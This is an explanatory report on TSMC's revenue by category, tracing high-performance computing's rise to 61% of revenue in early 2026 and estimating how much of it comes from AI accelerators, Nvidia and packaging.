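# High-performance computing at 61% of TSMC's revenue in early 2026, and TSMC's dependence on AI spending

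## What TSMC's high-performance computing figure counts

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's leading contract manufacturer of computer chips, which it makes to other companies' designs. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, including processors that train and run AI models. Each quarter it divides its revenue into six categories by what the chips go into. The largest category, high-performance computing (HPC), made up 61% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said on 16 April in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter the share was 68%, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call.

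TSMC's HPC category includes laptop processors and game console chips as well as AI chips, so the category's share of revenue is at best a rough measure of how much the company depends on AI. TSMC also has a narrower measure for AI chips, but publishes it far less often.

### How a foundry earns its money

A foundry manufactures chips for the companies that design them. TSMC pioneered the business of making only other companies' chips when it opened in 1987. According to its annual report for 2025, it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name, so it never competes with its customers. Its success helped the growth of "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which design chips but own no factories, or "fabs". In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers and had revenue of US$122 billion.

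TSMC's basic unit of business is the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across that holds hundreds of small chips or a few dozen very large ones. The customer supplies the chip design. TSMC turns it into a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit, and then runs the wafers through its factory. Its plants had the capacity to process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller wafers as their 300 mm equivalents.

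The cost of a wafer depends heavily on its process node, meaning the generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and those with smaller numbers are newer and fit more transistors into the same area. The numbers once described a physical dimension of the transistor but are now closer to brand names. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, after its 7, 5 and 3 nm generations, and it calls nodes of 7 nm and below "advanced". Its revenue tables have no line for 4 nm because it treats that technology as part of the 5 nm family. Old nodes stay in production for decades, and the tables still include 0.25 micron (250 nm) and older technologies.

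TSMC pays for the factories, and each generation costs more to equip than the last. Huang put capital spending for 2025 at $40.9 billion, about a third of that year's revenue, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach volume production. TSMC therefore has to commit the money long before it knows what orders it will get, and a half-empty fab costs nearly as much to own as a full one.

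The next step is packaging, which turns bare chips into something a circuit board can hold. AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models in data centres, need very fast access to memory, so the memory has to sit right beside them. TSMC's main method for this is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which places processors and stacks of memory side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a larger substrate that connects it to the rest of the machine. By joining several chips together, CoWoS also lets designers use more silicon than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a maximum area known as the reticle limit. Wei said in April that CoWoS capacity, like wafer capacity, was very tight, and that TSMC was turning to outside packaging firms for help.

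At least one other firm usually stands between TSMC and the companies that pay for AI data centres. A cloud company such as Microsoft buys servers containing accelerators from a designer such as Nvidia, which orders wafers and packaging from TSMC. Some cloud companies also commission their own chips, as Google does with its TPU, which shortens the chain. TSMC's revenue includes only what its direct customers pay it, which is a fraction of the price of a finished accelerator and a smaller fraction of the cost of a data centre. Its executives call the cloud companies their "customers' customers", but in January 2026 Wei reported that cloud companies were contacting TSMC directly to ask for capacity.

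Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the chips, and some pay in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* show that the company held NT$189.9 billion of these payments at the end of 2025. (The New Taiwan dollar, NT$, trades at about 32 to the US dollar.) That was down from NT$291.1 billion a year earlier, despite the tight supply.

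### The six categories

TSMC calls its categories "platforms" and sorts them by end use. The full-year figures for 2025 give a sense of their relative size.

| Category | Typical products | 2025 revenue (NT$ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers, base stations | 2,192.9 | 58% |
| Smartphone | Phone processors and their companion chips for radio, power, sensors and display | 1,110.8 | 29% |
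| Internet of Things | Smartwatches, AI glasses, smart appliances, industrial monitoring | 191.0 | 5% |
| Automotive | Driver assistance, dashboards and entertainment, in-car networks | 186.7 | 5% |
| Digital consumer electronics | Televisions, set-top boxes, digital cameras | 48.0 | 1% |
| Others | Everything else | 79.6 | 2% |

The first row comes from the annual report, where TSMC names those five kinds of equipment and adds "and more". The same report also lists HPC by type of chip: AI accelerators (both graphics processors, or GPUs, and custom designs), central processors (CPUs) for PCs, consumer graphics chips, server processors, high-speed networking chips, and field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after purchase. HPC therefore covers PCs, tablets, consoles and servers. It also covers network equipment, through the base stations that connect phones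 to the mobile network and the networking chips that link machines in a data centre.

TSMC counts tablet chips as high-performance computing (HPC) but not phone chips, even when the two are closely related. It also counts game console chips as HPC, but puts television chips under consumer electronics. Orders from a company that sells both phones and laptops, such as Apple, would be split between two categories.

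Because of this mix, HPC revenue can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. TSMC estimates that shipments of the main HPC devices grew 9% in 2025. It ranks AI servers first among the causes, but also credits PC upgrades and new consoles. For 2026, it expected PC shipments to fall and server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage.

TSMC uses DCE to mean digital consumer electronics, which brought in 1% of its revenue. AlphaSense wrongly expands the abbreviation as "Data Center Equipment", which could lead readers to think that the 1% came from data centres.

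### AI accelerator revenue

The narrower measure covers only chips for training or running AI models in data centres: GPUs, custom AI chips, and the controllers at the base of each stack of high-bandwidth memory. Other manufacturers make the memory. Jeff Su, TSMC's director of investor relations, restated this definition on the April call after Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, asked whether the company would start to include CPUs.

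Shi's question was reasonable, because every AI server needs CPUs alongside its accelerators, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, use them more heavily than chatbots do. Wei agreed that CPUs were becoming more important in AI data centres but said that TSMC could not tell a CPU going into an AI server from one going into an ordinary server. This is plausible, since the same model of processor can go into either machine, and a buyer further along the supply chain decides which. For now TSMC leaves all CPUs out, and Wei said only that it might reconsider some day.

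In January 2026 Wei put AI accelerators at a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's total revenue for 2025, while HPC made up 58%. AI accelerators, as TSMC defines them, were therefore roughly three-tenths of HPC. That definition leaves out the CPUs in AI servers and the networking chips that connect the accelerators, which would not sell in such numbers without the AI boom. TSMC's exposure to AI data centres in 2025 was therefore larger than its accelerator revenue but smaller than its HPC revenue, somewhere between the high teens and 58% of the total.

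AI accelerator revenue probably understates TSMC's AI-related sales by a growing amount. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described a resurgence of CPUs in AI data centres and said this demand came on top of demand for accelerators. He said that whichever of the main CPU designs prevails, almost all the companies behind them are TSMC customers. TSMC counts those processors in HPC revenue but not in AI accelerator revenue. This also matters for forecasts, because TSMC's long-range AI forecast, growth in the mid-to-high fifties of percent a year from 2024 to 2029, covers only accelerators.

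### Total revenue and wafer revenue

TSMC also publishes a split by process node, usually within a minute of the split by category. The two sets of percentages have different denominators, which is easy to miss. The 61% for HPC is a share of total revenue, while the 25% that TSMC (2026) reported for 3 nm chips in its April press release is a share of "total wafer revenue".

TSMC's wafer revenue was NT$968.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, out of total revenue of NT$1,134.1 billion, according to its *2026Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). The other NT$166.0 billion, nearly 15% of the total, is listed only as "others". TSMC does not itemise that line, but it probably includes packaging and masks, since the company describes its business as manufacturing, packaging, testing, computer-aided design and making masks. Each node's share is therefore higher as a percentage of wafer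 revenue than of total revenue.

| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Share of wafer revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 246.0 | 25% | 22% |
| 5 nm | 351.2 | 36% | 31% |
| 7 nm | 128.8 | 13% | 11% |
| All advanced nodes | 726.0 | 75% | 64% |

TSMC's own figure for advanced nodes is 74%, the sum of the three rounded shares. But a report that advanced chips made up 74% of TSMC's sales in the quarter would be about ten percentage points too high.

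HPC revenue includes more than wafers. The six categories add up to total revenue, so they must include the NT$166.0 billion of non-wafer revenue. The category TSMC labels "others", which differs from the product line of the same name, held only NT$25.0 billion, so at least NT$141 billion of non-wafer revenue fell under the five named categories. TSMC does not publish how much went to each, but it lists CoWoS packaging among the services of its HPC platform, and the packaging of an AI accelerator presumably counts as HPC revenue along with the wafer it came from.

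There is no way to convert between TSMC's split by category and its split by node, because phones, AI accelerators, memory controllers, cars and connected devices all use 3 nm wafers, and TSMC does not publish a table of categories by node.

### What TSMC does not publish

TSMC gives no quarterly figure for AI. It reports HPC revenue every quarter, as a share rounded to the nearest percentage point and, in its accounts, as an amount rounded to the nearest thousand New Taiwan dollars. For AI accelerators in 2025, it gave a spoken estimate of "high-teens" for their share of the whole year's revenue. That could mean 17% or 19%, a difference of about $2.4 billion. Any figure for TSMC's AI chip revenue in a single quarter is therefore an outside estimate. TSMC also does not break HPC down by product, so its accounts contain no separate figures for PC processors, consoles or networking chips.

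TSMC also doesn't name the customers behind the figure. In its annual accounts, it lists each customer that brings in at least 10% of revenue, but only by letter, as with Customer A and Customer B for 2025. Analysts work out who these are from other companies' filings and the size of the sums. TSMC normally declines to discuss particular customers on calls, although Wei confirmed in April, in answer to a question about competition, that Intel and Tesla were customers.

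In its accounts, TSMC assigns revenue to countries mainly by where its customers are headquartered. On that basis, the United States accounted for 75% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, regardless of where the chips ended up.

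## 2019 to 2023: computing chips catch up with phone chips

In 2019 phone chips were TSMC's main business, with 49% of revenue against 30% for HPC, according to S&P Global. By 2023 HPC had overtaken them, with 43% against 38% for phone chips. AI played only a small part in HPC's rise to "just over 40%", the share from which writers often measure its later rise to 61%.

| Year | HPC share | Smartphone share | Total revenue (US$ billion) | HPC revenue, approx. (US$ billion) | Smartphone revenue, approx. (US$ billion) |
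|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30% | 49% | 34.6 | 10 | 17 |
| 2020 | 33% | 48% | 45.5 | 15 | 22 |
| 2021 | 37% (estimate) | 44% (estimate) | 56.8 | 21 | 25 |
| 2022 | 41% | 39% | 75.9 | 31 | 30 |
| 2023 | 43% | 38% | 69.3 | 30 | 26 |

The 2020 shares come from TSMC's annual report, and the 2022 and 2023 shares from the results TSMC (2024) published that January. The 2021 shares are estimates. According to Gizchina's *TSMC's revenue in 2021 reached $56.8 billion*, HPC revenue grew 34% that year and smartphone revenue 8%. TSMC (2022) reported that total revenue grew 18.5% in New Taiwan dollars. Applying those rates to the 2020 shares gives 37% for HPC and 44% for smartphones. The dollar totals for 2019 and 2020 are also calculated, by working back from the 2021 total with TSMC's published growth rates, such as the 24.9% for 2021 in its *2021 Business Overview*.

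HPC first overtook phones in the first quarter of 2022, with 41% of TSMC's revenue to phones' 40%, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2022). Phones had led by 44% to 37% one quarter earlier. Phone revenue rose 1% between the two quarters, while HPC revenue rose 26%. *TSMC's Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022), from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, put HPC sales for the quarter at $7.2 billion, nearly 60% more than a year before.

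High-performance computing's lead over phones was not yet secure. In the last quarter of 2023, each made up 43% of revenue, after phone revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter. Phone orders are seasonal, so yearly shares show the trend better than any single quarter.

### Why HPC grew faster

Little of HPC's growth came from higher device sales. TSMC's HPC revenue rose 39% in 2020, while by its estimate shipments of the main HPC devices rose 11%, helped by home working and new 5G base stations. In 2022 HPC revenue grew by nearly half in dollars, even though device shipments fell 11%. TSMC was earning much more per device, partly because the chips were moving to newer, more expensive nodes and partly because it was winning work that other factories used to do.

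Some of that work came from AMD, Intel's main rival in x86 processors, which run most PCs and servers. In 2019 AMD launched its first 7 nm PC and server processors, with TSMC making the 7 nm parts. AMD's previous manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, had abandoned its own 7 nm process the year before. In TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan spoke of TSMC's success in the x86 market at 7 nm and asked how much further it could go, but Wei would not discuss it. The newsletter techsoda judged AMD very likely to be a customer that supplied 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2023. If so, AMD paid TSMC about $7.6 billion that year, equal to a quarter of TSMC's HPC revenue.

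Apple brought TSMC more business in late 2020, when it began to replace the Intel processors in its Mac computers with its own M-series chips. TSMC makes these chips, whereas Intel had made the old processors in its own factories. Counterpoint Research believed that the M-series chips, which also go into tablets, made Apple TSMC's largest HPC customer by 2021, ahead of AMD, Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Intel. If this inference is right, TSMC's largest HPC customer when HPC overtook phones was buying chips for laptops and tablets.

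Data centres were the other source of growth, well before ChatGPT. In January 2021 Wei named CPUs, networking chips and AI accelerators as the main growth areas within HPC. In 2022 consumer demand for computers was weak, but server and data-centre upgrades stayed "relatively healthy", according to TSMC's annual report. Counterpoint Research expected server shipments to grow only 5–8% that year but cloud companies' capital spending to grow 23%. It cited AI services, the metaverse and autonomous driving as reasons for building data centres. It listed data-centre GPUs among the HPC chips then in production on TSMC's 7 nm family of nodes, along with PC graphics chips, CPUs and processors for mining cryptocurrency.

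The loss of Huawei's orders explains less of HPC's catch-up with smartphones than it first appears to. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had been a major TSMC customer until US export rules cut off its supply in September 2020. TSMC did not publish the size of the loss, but customers based in China fell from 17% of its revenue in 2020 to 6% in the first quarter of 2021, which suggests the loss was large. But the smartphone share rose to 51% in the last quarter of 2020, the first full quarter without Huawei, as other companies launched 5G phones, while HPC revenue fell 14%. Huawei had also bought chips for base stations and servers, which TSMC counts as HPC, so its departure hurt both categories.

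Slower growth across the whole phone market held back TSMC's phone revenue after 2020. In 2020, phone shipments fell 9%, but TSMC's phone revenue rose 23%, helped by 5G models that contain more silicon. In 2021, shipments recovered by about 6% and TSMC's phone revenue rose only 8%. In January 2022, SemiWiki quoted a TSMC executive as saying the company's phone business would grow in line with the number of phones sold.

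### The slump of 2023

TSMC's revenue fell 8.7% in 2023, to $69.3 billion. It fell only 4.5% in New Taiwan dollars because that currency had weakened. Customers had built up too much stock, and high inflation, rising interest rates and a slow recovery in China reduced demand for electronics. Measured in New Taiwan dollars, revenue fell 8% in smartphones, 17% in the Internet of Things and 16% in consumer electronics, but rose 15% in automotive.

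In 2023, HPC revenue was flat in New Taiwan dollars and fell by about 4% in US dollars. Its share of TSMC's revenue still rose from 41% to 43%, because total revenue fell by more. The AI boom began that year, so falling sales of other computing chips must have roughly cancelled out the growth in AI chips. Counterpoint Research (2023) blamed weak demand for phones and PCs for the fall in TSMC's factory utilisation that spring.

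Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, fell sharply in 2023. TSMC did not publish a rate, but the *Operational Highlights* chapter of its 2023 annual report gives enough data for a rough estimate. In 2022 capacity and output were both between 15 and 16 million wafers, so the factories were close to full. In 2023 capacity grew to between 16 and 17 million wafers while output dropped to between 11 and 12 million, which puts utilisation between 65% and 75%.

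TSMC shipped 21% fewer wafers in 2023 than in 2022, but its cost of revenue rose 8%. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the price of factories and tools over several years, rose 22% as the company started up its 3 nm lines. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, fell from 59.6% to 54.4%. The drop between the fourth quarters of the two years was steeper, from 62.2% to 53.0%. TSMC attributed the full-year decline in margin mainly to lower utilisation and the 3 nm start-up. Net income for the year fell 17.5%.

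Gross margin fell about half as much as Huang's own rule implied. In January 2021 he had said that each percentage point of utilisation moves gross margin by about 0.4 points, so a drop of 25 to 30 points in utilisation would lower margin by 10 to 12 points. The weaker New Taiwan dollar offset nearly 2 points of the loss, by another of Huang's rules. TSMC also took in about 20% more New Taiwan dollars per wafer than in 2022, as 5 nm and 3 nm chips made up more of its sales, although those wafers cost more to make. Huang's utilisation rule was probably meant for small changes near full capacity, and it seems to overstate the effect of a large one.

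### What TSMC expected from AI

TSMC gave its first figures for AI in the middle of this slump, in its *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). Wei said that "server AI processors" brought in approximately 6% of revenue. That measure included CPUs that train or run AI models, which today's measure excludes.

HPC made up 44% of revenue in that quarter, so AI processors were only about one-seventh of HPC revenue. They also do not account for most of the rise in HPC's share since 2019. Even if TSMC had sold no AI chips in 2019, the rest of HPC would still have grown from 30% of revenue that year to about 37% in 2023.

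Wei forecast that AI processor revenue would grow at close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of TSMC's total revenue. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Growth of 50% a year would multiply AI revenue by 7.6 in five years, which would more than double its share unless TSMC's total revenue nearly quadrupled, growing by about 31% a year. The company's own target was 15–20% a year. At that pace AI would have reached 18–23% of revenue, so the low-teens figure looks cautious even by TSMC's own assumptions. AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of revenue by 2025, three years before the forecast period ended.

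TSMC's executives were unsure how long the surge would last. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how they could tell whether the demand was real when customers were racing to book capacity. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, replied that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over the long term, or say whether it would continue into 2024. TSMC's forecast assumed that a certain percentage of data-centre processors would be AI processors, and Liu said the company had yet to fit its model to real data, though he was sure of the direction. He also said that AI chips were taking money from ordinary server processors while cloud companies' budgets were fixed, which helps explain why HPC revenue was flat in 2023. He said those budgets would grow once AI services brought in revenue.

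Wei told analysts that AI demand was not enough to offset weakness elsewhere, and cut the forecast for 2023 from a low-to-mid single-digit decline to a decline of around 10%. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether almost every application other than AI would be weak in the second half, and Wei said yes.

TSMC was also limited by its packaging capacity. Demand for CoWoS climbed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and generative AI took off. By July 2023 Wei could promise enough wafers for AI chips but not enough CoWoS, so TSMC had idle wafer capacity while it struggled to fill AI orders. CoWoS packages are also large. In 2023 TSMC began volume production of silicon bases of about 2,700 square millimetres each, 3.3 times the reticle limit. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 25 of them.

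TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024, and Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. The extra demand had little visible effect on the 2023 accounts, in which revenue from everything other than wafers (mainly packaging, testing, masks, design services and royalties) rose less than 3%. In January 2024 Wei was still forecasting AI growth of 50% a year, as Clarke reported in *AI to drive strong chip market growth in 2024, says TSMC*.

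### Where to start the comparison

HPC made up 46% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024), and 61% in early 2026, a rise of 15 percentage points in two years. "Just over 40%" is too low a starting point for that period. It best fits 2022, when HPC's share was 41%, followed by 2023, when it was 43%.

HPC's share of first-quarter revenue was 35% in 2021, 41% in 2022, 44% in 2023 and 46% in 2024. Comparing first quarters avoids a seasonal distortion, because phone sales are usually low in that quarter, which raises HPC's share. This effect explains most of the increase from 43% in the last quarter of 2023 to 46% in the next, when phone revenue fell 16% and HPC revenue rose only 3%. It also inflates the 18-point rise measured from the 2023 average, which compares a full year with a first quarter.

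## 2024 and 2025: Nvidia overtakes Apple

HPC rose from 43% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Phone chips fell from 38% to 29% over those two years because revenue from them grew more slowly. It rose 23% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, compared with 58% and 48% for HPC, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2023. By 2025 it accounted for nearly a fifth and had replaced Apple as the largest customer.

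### Customers A and B

| Customer (inferred) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | below 10% | NT$352.3 billion (12%) | NT$727.0 billion (19%) |
| Apple | NT$546.6 billion (25%) | NT$624.3 billion (22%) | NT$645.2 billion (17%) |
| Probably AMD | NT$241.2 billion (11%) | below 10% | below 10% |

TSMC's annual reports give the amounts but identify the customers only by letter, and TSMC reassigns the letters each year by rank. In the 2024 report, customer A accounted for 22% of that year's revenue and customer B for 12%. TSMC swapped the two letters in its 2025 report. Both reports list the same 2024 amounts, so the customers are easy to match.

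TSMC has not confirmed who the two customers are. When Culpium asked chief financial officer Wendell Huang about the ranking in January 2026, he replied, "We don't discuss that." The best evidence is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia has dethroned Apple as TSMC's largest customer* reports that he said on a podcast that month that Nvidia was now TSMC's largest customer. After TSMC published its 2025 figures, Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* took Customer A to be Nvidia and Customer B to be Apple.

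The growth rates are consistent with Customer A being Nvidia and Customer B being Apple. Customer B paid TSMC 3% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Culpium expected Apple's product sales to grow 3.6% that year. Customer A paid 106% more, while Culpium expected Nvidia's sales to grow 62% in its financial year to January 2026. That match is looser, but Nvidia was still growing fast and has to order chips months before it sells them, so its payments to TSMC could rise faster than its sales. No other TSMC customer is known to have been large enough and growing fast enough to be Customer A.

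Outside estimates of customer shares can still be inaccurate. techsoda named Nvidia as the second-largest customer of 2023, with 11% of revenue. TSMC's table rules this out, because it lists the 11% customer of 2023 and the 12% customer of 2024 under different letters. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, put Apple's 2025 spending at $24 billion, or 20% of TSMC's revenue, while the amount for Customer B works out at about $21 billion.

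Apple had been TSMC's anchor customer for a decade. TSMC committed $10 billion in 2013 to factories for Apple's phone chips, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, who estimate that Apple's share of TSMC's revenue grew from 9% in 2014 to 25% at its peak. Apple paid TSMC more in 2025 than in any earlier year in the table, but its share fell by five percentage points because TSMC's total revenue grew ten times as fast as Apple's orders.

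### How much of the rise came from Nvidia

Nvidia's chips are nearly all HPC products, apart from some that go into cars, so subtracting Nvidia's payments from TSMC's HPC revenue gives a reasonable estimate of HPC revenue from other customers.

| | 2024 (NT$ billion) | 2025 (NT$ billion) | Growth | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 352.3 | 727.0 | 106% | 12% | 19% |
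| Rest of HPC | 1,124.6 | 1,466.0 | 30% | 39% | 38% |
| Smartphone | 1,005.1 | 1,110.8 | 11% | 35% | 29% |
| Everything else | 412.3 | 505.3 | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Total | 2,894.3 | 3,809.1 | 32% | 100% | 100% |

HPC revenue from other customers grew at almost the same pace as TSMC's total revenue, so its share barely changed. Nvidia alone explains the rise in HPC's share from 51% to 58%. It also accounted for 41% of TSMC's revenue growth that year, while Apple accounted for 2%.

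The other HPC customers brought in two-thirds of the category's revenue in 2025, and their 30% growth would be very good for most chip companies. Some of them also design AI accelerators, while others sell products with little connection to AI data centres. For example, heise online's *Chip manufacturing* lists Intel among the presumed largest buyers of 3 nm wafers, and Intel has used TSMC's 3 nm process mainly for PC processors.

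The same calculation gives only a lower limit for 2024. Nvidia was below the 10% threshold in 2023, so it paid TSMC less than NT$216 billion that year. Its payments therefore rose by at least NT$136 billion in 2024, while HPC revenue rose by about NT$550 billion. Nvidia accounted for at least a quarter of that growth, and possibly much more.

### The accelerators of 2024 and 2025

Four companies designed most of the AI accelerators that TSMC made in these years.

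| Accelerator | Designer | Process for the main chips | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Nvidia | 4N, in the 5 nm family | CoWoS, one large chip |
| Blackwell (B200) | Nvidia | 4NP, in the 5 nm family | CoWoS-L, two large chips |
| TPU v6 | Google, with Broadcom | 5 nm | CoWoS |
| Trainium2 | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | 5 nm | CoWoS |
| MI300 | AMD | 5 nm, stacked on 6 nm base chips | 3D stacking and CoWoS |
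| MI350 | AMD | 3 nm, stacked on 6 nm base chips | 3D stacking and CoWoS |

Nearly all of these chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon used TSMC's 5 nm family, introduced in 2020, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. Most capacity on the newer 3 nm lines had gone to phone and PC chips, with Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek among the main customers.

As a result, TSMC's revenue from 5 nm wafers grew unusually fast for an ageing node. It rose 37% from 2024 to 2025, an increase of NT$319 billion. Revenue from 3 nm wafers rose only slightly more, by NT$335 billion, even though 3 nm was the newest technology then in full production.

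Hopper was Nvidia's main data-centre product in 2024, and Blackwell took over in 2025. The main difference for TSMC is that Blackwell's B200 uses about twice as much silicon as Hopper's H100. The H100 has one chip of 814 mm², close to the reticle limit, the largest area a single exposure can print. Nvidia could not make the chip much bigger, so it put two of about that size into each B200 and linked them to work as one processor. Together they hold 208 billion transistors, according to TechRadar.

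Joining two such chips to their memory takes a larger package. Earlier versions of CoWoS placed everything on one sheet of silicon, which is harder to make at larger sizes. CoWoS-L, the version in Blackwell, uses small silicon bridges set into a cheaper base, so fine wiring is needed only where chips meet. In 2025 TSMC certified a base 5.5 times the reticle limit, up from 3.3 times in 2023, for volume production in 2026.

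Google and Amazon do not appear among TSMC's largest customers, partly because other companies help bring their chips to production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip as outside partners to Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group. Epoch AI assigns the wafers to Google and Amazon because they are the end customers. TSMC may well record the partner as the buyer, so a large TPU order would probably raise Broadcom's total.

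### Chips per wafer

An accelerator uses far more of a wafer than a phone chip does. A standard formula estimates how many rectangular chips of area A fit on a round wafer of radius r:

chips per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the chip. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge, which take up a larger share of the wafer when chips are large. For a 300 mm wafer, r is 150 mm and the area is about 70,700 mm². A phone chip of 100 mm² gives 707 − 67, or 640 chips. Hopper, at 814 mm², gives 87 − 23, or about 63. Blackwell's chips are slightly smaller, at about 800 mm², so a wafer holds 64, enough for 32 B200s.

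Defects widen the gap. A speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of Blackwell's chips work, with 60% the likeliest figure. In the simplest model, which scatters defects at random, the same density of defects would leave about 94% of the phone chips working. One wafer would then yield some 600 phone chips or the silicon for 19 B200s. (In practice designers rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so real losses can be smaller.)

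| Product | Chip area | Chips per wafer | Working units per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 100 mm² | 640 | about 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 63 | about 38 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 × 800 mm² | 64 | about 19 |

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer on Blackwell's 4NP process. Spread over 19 B200s, that comes to about $900 of silicon each, against $28 for a phone chip at the same wafer price. TSMC's average wafer price in 2025 was much lower, at about $7,000, because many of its wafers came from cheaper, older nodes. That average is its wafer revenue divided by the 15.0 million wafers it shipped that year, according to TSMC (2026).

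TSMC's average revenue per wafer was about $6,000 in 2024, when it shipped 12.9 million wafers (TSMC, 2025). In 2025, it shipped 16% more wafers and took in 12% more New Taiwan dollars for each, and the two increases added similar amounts to wafer revenue. Advanced nodes' share of wafer revenue rose from 58% in 2023 to 74% in 2025, which probably explains most of the increase in revenue per wafer.

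Silicon is a small part of an accelerator's production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the processor silicon at less than 15% of the total, in line with the $900 above. Tom's Hardware reported a similar total, about $6,000, from an analyst at Raymond James. TSMC would earn roughly $2,000 from each B200 for silicon and packaging together, or between 5% and 7% of the $30,000 to $40,000 selling price Jensen Huang had given.

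TSMC's share of spending on accelerator components has also been shrinking, although its AI revenue was rising quickly. Epoch AI tracked component spending for all four designers' accelerators from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the total and packaging fell from 19% to 15%, while processor silicon stayed near 13–14%.

Accelerators still used a modest share of TSMC's advanced wafers, because phones sell in such large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took about 12% of the world's production of 3–5 nm processor silicon in 2025, but more than 90% of CoWoS packaging and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory. This suggests that packaging and memory, rather than wafers, limited the supply of accelerators that year. This may have changed by January 2026, when the cloud companies told Wei that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. By then, TSMC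 was converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm.

### Accelerator and packaging revenue

TSMC said AI accelerators made up about a mid-teens percentage of its revenue in 2024 and a high-teens percentage in 2025. If those shares were 15% and 18%, revenue from AI accelerators rose about 63%, from roughly $13.5 billion to $22 billion. This estimate is sensitive to rounding. Growth was 44% if the shares were 16% and 17%, and 84% if they were 14% and 19%.

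Wendell Huang told analysts on the January 2026 call that advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. Packaging revenue rose from about $7 billion to a little over $12 billion. It accounted for nearly all of the growth in TSMC's non-wafer revenue in 2025, and Huang expected it to reach a low-teens percentage of total revenue in 2026.

Accelerator revenue and packaging revenue almost certainly overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together. TSMC does not say whether its accelerator figure includes packaging, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check:

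- **Wafers.** TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers brought in 52% of total revenue in 2025. If accelerators used 12% of them, that is about 6% of total revenue.
- **Packaging.** If accelerators used nine-tenths of a packaging business worth slightly over 10% of revenue, that is another 9% or so.

The sum is about 15%, a little below TSMC's high-teens figure, and wafers alone would come to far less. If these estimates are roughly right, TSMC counts the packaging as accelerator revenue and earns more from packaging these chips than from making their silicon. Packaging is also the larger amount in the B200 estimate, at $1,100 compared with $900 for silicon.

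Nvidia's payments made up 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, at least as much as TSMC's figure for all designers' accelerators combined. Since Google, Amazon and AMD must account for some of that accelerator revenue, a substantial part of Nvidia's payments must have been for other products, such as graphics chips for PCs, the networking chips that link its accelerators, and the CPUs sold with them. The networking chips and CPUs also go into AI data centres.

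### The autumn dip of 2025

HPC's share did not climb steadily through 2025. It peaked at 60% in the second quarter and ended the year at 55%.

| Quarter of 2025 | HPC share | Smartphone share | Total revenue (US$ billion) | HPC revenue, approx. (US$ billion) | Smartphone revenue, approx. (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 28% | 25.5 | 15.0 | 7.1 |
| Second | 60% | 27% | 30.1 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
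| Third | 57% | 30% | 33.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Fourth | 55% | 32% | 33.7 | 18.5 | 10.8 |

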